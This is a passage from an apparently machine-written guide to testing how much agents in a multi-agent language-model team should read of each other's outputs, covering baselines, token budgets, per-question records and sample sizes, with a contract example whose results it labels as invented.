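| Full sharing | Every earlier output | Crediting the choice of messages with a gain that any messages would bring |
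| Proposed lists | The outputs the designer chose | |
| Random lists | As many outputs as in the proposed lists, drawn at random | Crediting the choice of messages with a gain that came from reading less |

If the team mixes models, the single agent should use the strongest one. When the facts are divided, the first two arms also serve as the trial runs described earlier. A further run in which agents must find their facts in whole documents, as in *TeamGym*, separates losses from searching from losses from communication.

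Each random list should be as long as the proposed list it replaces and include only outputs that exist by that step. Drawing new lists for every question prevents one lucky draw from determining the result. Random lists can be hard to outperform, since choosing at random which agents could see each other worked as well as a learned graph in Wang and colleagues' debates.

Published random baselines often change more than what agents read. The one in *GoAgent* (2026) also assigns the agents' roles at random. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), a language model chooses a team structure for each question. Replacing the model's choice with a random one lowered the score of a Qwen3-8B team from 76.7% to 70.6% on medical questions, and from 73.3% to 66.7% (two questions) on the 30-question AIME 2025. The random choice changed the whole structure, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the access lists.

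If the agents revise their answers after reading each other's, the agents in the separate arm should revise as often, each seeing only its own earlier answer. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, made this comparison in 12 multiple-choice settings and started every arm from the same saved first answers. Debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than revising alone when a tied vote counted as wrong. When a tie instead earned the average credit of a random pick among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of debate's advantage came from breaking ties, so the designer should decide how to score ties before the test.

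### Making the budgets equal

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team in simulated customer service conversations. In a pilot run, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. The team would therefore have used up a cap on total tokens mostly by rereading its prompts. Yang and Shi instead capped written tokens, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents, with one running total for the whole team. The cap was four times the number of tokens the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation (75th percentile).

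This method doesn't count the tokens agents read, which matters for access rules because full sharing mainly adds to what they read. The designer can cap written tokens and report the tokens read and the total price alongside accuracy.

A token cap can also cause failures. With Gemini 3 Flash on telephone support, the single agent solved 91.3% of the tasks and the team 10.7%, but 68% of the team's conversations ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the cap in the three settings where the single agent was weakest, the team at best matched the single agent while writing 5.5 times as much.

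The logs also showed that the orchestrator gave orders to a database agent without being able to see the definitions of that agent's tools, which is itself an access problem. Across 13 combinations of model and type of task, only 25% of the orders to change a record were carried out exactly as written. In a small trial with the definitions in the orchestrator's context, 13 of 18 were. Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change, so their result may reflect the missing definitions more than how teams perform in general. A designer should look for such faults in the logs before comparing scores.

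### An example of measuring accuracy and cost

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with six teams, all running on GPT-4.1. Each system answered the same 3,302 questions three times. The questions came from ten sets covering mathematics, reasoning, reading, programming, following instructions and looking up facts.

| System | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
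|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent with tools | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | Evolves its agents' instructions | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | Agents with different roles discuss the answer | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents debate candidate answers | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | A controller plans and assigns subtasks | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | Agents play roles and exchange messages | 68.6% | 7,725 |
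| AutoGen | Agents hold a conversation | 67.9% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs, using 27% more tokens. About 65 of its 101 extra right answers per run came from one set of reasoning puzzles, BBH. On the other nine sets combined, it led by 1.2 points.

ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was less accurate overall, but its results varied by task. It scored 85.3% on following instructions, compared with 63.1% for the single agent, and 4.4% on AIME math problems, compared with 48.9%. For a developer with one kind of task, the results for that kind are more useful than overall accuracy.

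The ranking also changed when the model changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Jarvis scored 46.7% in a single run, while the single agent scored 37.6% and used more tokens. When both ran on Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9% and Jarvis scored 26.1%.

Fu and colleagues gave all the systems the same limits on steps but no common token budget. The systems also differ in their roles, instructions and number of calls. The study can therefore help a developer choose between complete systems, but it doesn't measure the effect of what their agents read.

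### What to record besides accuracy

Overall accuracy can hide changes in opposite directions. In one test by Li and colleagues, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions. The majority answer was right on 76.0% of the questions before the debate and 75.5% after it, but the debate changed the result on 11 questions.

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 |
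| Wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

Counting only the right answers that a team loses, and not the wrong ones it corrects, can lead to the wrong decision. In 6,525 debates among small models, returning the first vote every time would have saved 251 right answers but given up 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Losses outnumbered corrections in a sample of ChatEval's arithmetic answers that Fu and colleagues examined. Between the first agent's answer and the final output, 36 of 371 answers went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right.

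The designer should also record unanimous wrong answers and the effective number of voters, both before and after the agents read one another. Batra and colleagues compared accuracy and unanimous errors only on questions where code could read every agent's answer, because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and would have made the first vote look worse. They also calculated the effective number of voters separately for questions on which the first answers differed, because questions that all agents find easy or all find hard raise the correlation even when the agents haven't read one another.

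To trace facts, the designer lists the facts each answer requires and checks which of them appear in the deciding agent's context. Chu and Shen made this check exact by numbering the facts. The agents chose which numbers to send, and code copied the matching facts into the messages, so no agent could reword them.

Together, these records can show whether the agents shared too little or too much.

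| Record | Sign of too little sharing | Sign of too much sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Needed facts | Some don't reach the deciding agent | All arrive, but the answer is still wrong |
| Changed answers | Few corrections | Many right answers lost after reading |
| Unanimous wrong answers | Common when a fact is missing | Common even when all the facts are present |
| Effective number of voters | Little change after contact | Falls towards one, with no gain in accuracy |
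| Tokens read | Few, and full sharing is more accurate | Many, and shorter lists are at least as accurate |

Unanimous wrong answers appear in both columns because agents that lack the same fact tend to make the same mistake, even in isolation. So the designer should count these answers separately for questions where the agents received all the facts. More agreement can also be a good sign, for example when a message supplies a missing fact and every agent uses it correctly.

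### How many questions the test needs

Two arms that answer the same questions differ only where one is right and the other is wrong. Score a question +1 if only the proposed lists give the right answer, −1 if only the other arm does, and 0 otherwise. If the arms disagree on a share d of the questions and their accuracies differ by δ, the average score is δ and its variance is d − δ². The sample-size formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, then becomes

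N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists. With 10% disagreement and a difference of 3 points,

N = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 864 questions.

The arms would disagree on about 86 of these questions, with 56 favouring one arm and 30 favouring the other. If they disagreed on 30% of the questions, the test would need about 2,600 questions.

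Many common test sets are smaller than this. The next table gives the smallest difference each can detect with 80% power when two arms disagree on 10% of the questions.

| Test set | Questions | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | None |
| GAIA | 165 | 6.7 points |
| GPQA | 198 | 6.2 points |
| One of Fu and colleagues' larger sets | 400 | 4.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 points |
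| All ten of Fu and colleagues' sets | 3,302 | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 points |

If two arms disagree on 10% of AIME questions, they disagree on only three. Even if all three favoured the same arm, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time. On GAIA, Jarvis and ChatEval disagreed on 51 of the 163 tasks that Fu and colleagues could match. With that much disagreement, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, and the observed difference was 9.

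The formula is much older than language models, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applied the same reasoning to earlier language software. Having the agents answer each question several times reduces the effect of random variation in their answers, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the formula that accounts for repeated answers.

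Comparing the proposed lists with each of the four other arms creates four chances of a false positive. Dividing the significance level by four corrects for this but raises the number of questions needed from 864 to about 1,230. Alternatively, researchers can choose one main comparison in advance, usually the one with full sharing.

Related questions also provide less evidence than independent ones. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of an MMLU-Pro leaderboard were too small for the test to detect reliably. That number rose to six when the calculation accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject. Similarly, ten questions about one contract are weaker evidence than one question about each of ten contracts.

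### A contract example

Suppose a customer wants to know how much a supplier owes for a late delivery. Agent 1 has the contract, and agent 2 has the delivery records and letters. Their departments don't allow anyone to copy the files, so agents 1 and 2 can only send reports. Agents 3, 4 and 5 each calculate the amount, and code counts their answers as votes.

The contract price is €200,000, and the penalty for late delivery is 1% of the price per week, excluding weeks when the customer's site is closed. According to the records, the delivery was eight weeks late, and according to one letter, the site was closed for two of those weeks. The correct penalty is therefore 6 × 1% × €200,000 = €12,000.

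The designer wants independent reports and independent calculations, and proposes these lists:

| Agent | Task | Proposed list | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report what the contract says | Empty | Empty |
| 2 | Report what the records say | Empty | 1 |
| 3 | Calculate | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Calculate | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Calculate | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Before running the test, the designer writes down what failure would look like. If agent 2 doesn't know about the rule on closed weeks, it may leave out the letter, and all three calculators will then answer €16,000, which would be a sign of too little sharing. If the calculators have all the facts but repeat agent 3's mistake, such as €1,200, they are sharing too much.

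With the random lists too, agents 1 and 2 see no outputs, and agents 3, 4 and 5 see two each. Agent 3 always gets the two reports, because nothing else exists yet. Agent 4 gets both reports a third of the time, and agent 5 a sixth of the time. Otherwise, agents 4 and 5 read at least one other calculator's work.

The test uses 1,000 cases from different contracts. A single agent, which may read copies of the files in full, makes three attempts and takes a vote, so it has as many chances to calculate as the team. **All the results in the next table are invented.** The last three columns cover only cases where all the needed facts reached at least two of the team's three calculators, or two of the single agent's three attempts.

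| Arm (invented results) | Right answers | Facts arrived | Right when facts arrived | Unanimous and wrong | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with everything | 94.2% | 100% | 94.2% | 0.5% | 2.7 |
| Separate answers with a vote | 2.0% | 0% | | | |
| Full sharing | 81.2% | 93% | 87.0% | 11.3% | 1.1 |
| Proposed lists | 75.2% | 79% | 94.2% | 0.5% | 2.7 |
| Random lists | 67.8% | 77% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 1.4 |

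Full sharing is six points more accurate than the proposed lists, but the other columns show that each design gets a different part right. Under full sharing, agent 2 reads the contract report before writing its own, so the needed facts arrive more often. But the calculators also read one another, so three of them are only slightly more reliable than one. With the proposed lists, the calculations are as reliable as the single agent's, but a needed fact is missing in 21% of the cases.

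The random lists do worse than the proposed ones, even though they are just as long. So the benefit of giving the calculators the two reports, and not each other's work, doesn't come from list length alone.

The results point to one change, which is to let agent 2 read agent 1's report.

| Agent | Revised list |
|---|---|
| 1 | Empty |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1, 2 |

The facts should now arrive in 93% of the cases, as they do under full sharing, and the calculators should still be right in 94.2% of those, so accuracy should be about 88%. The agents read seven outputs per case, compared with six under the proposed lists and ten under full sharing.

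The designer needs new contracts to test this prediction, because the change was based on the first 1,000 cases. The predicted lead over full sharing is 6.7 points. If the two designs disagree on 15% of the cases, about 255 new contracts are enough to detect that lead. If agent 2 still leaves out needed facts after reading the contract's rules, it needs a clearer instruction or a stronger model.
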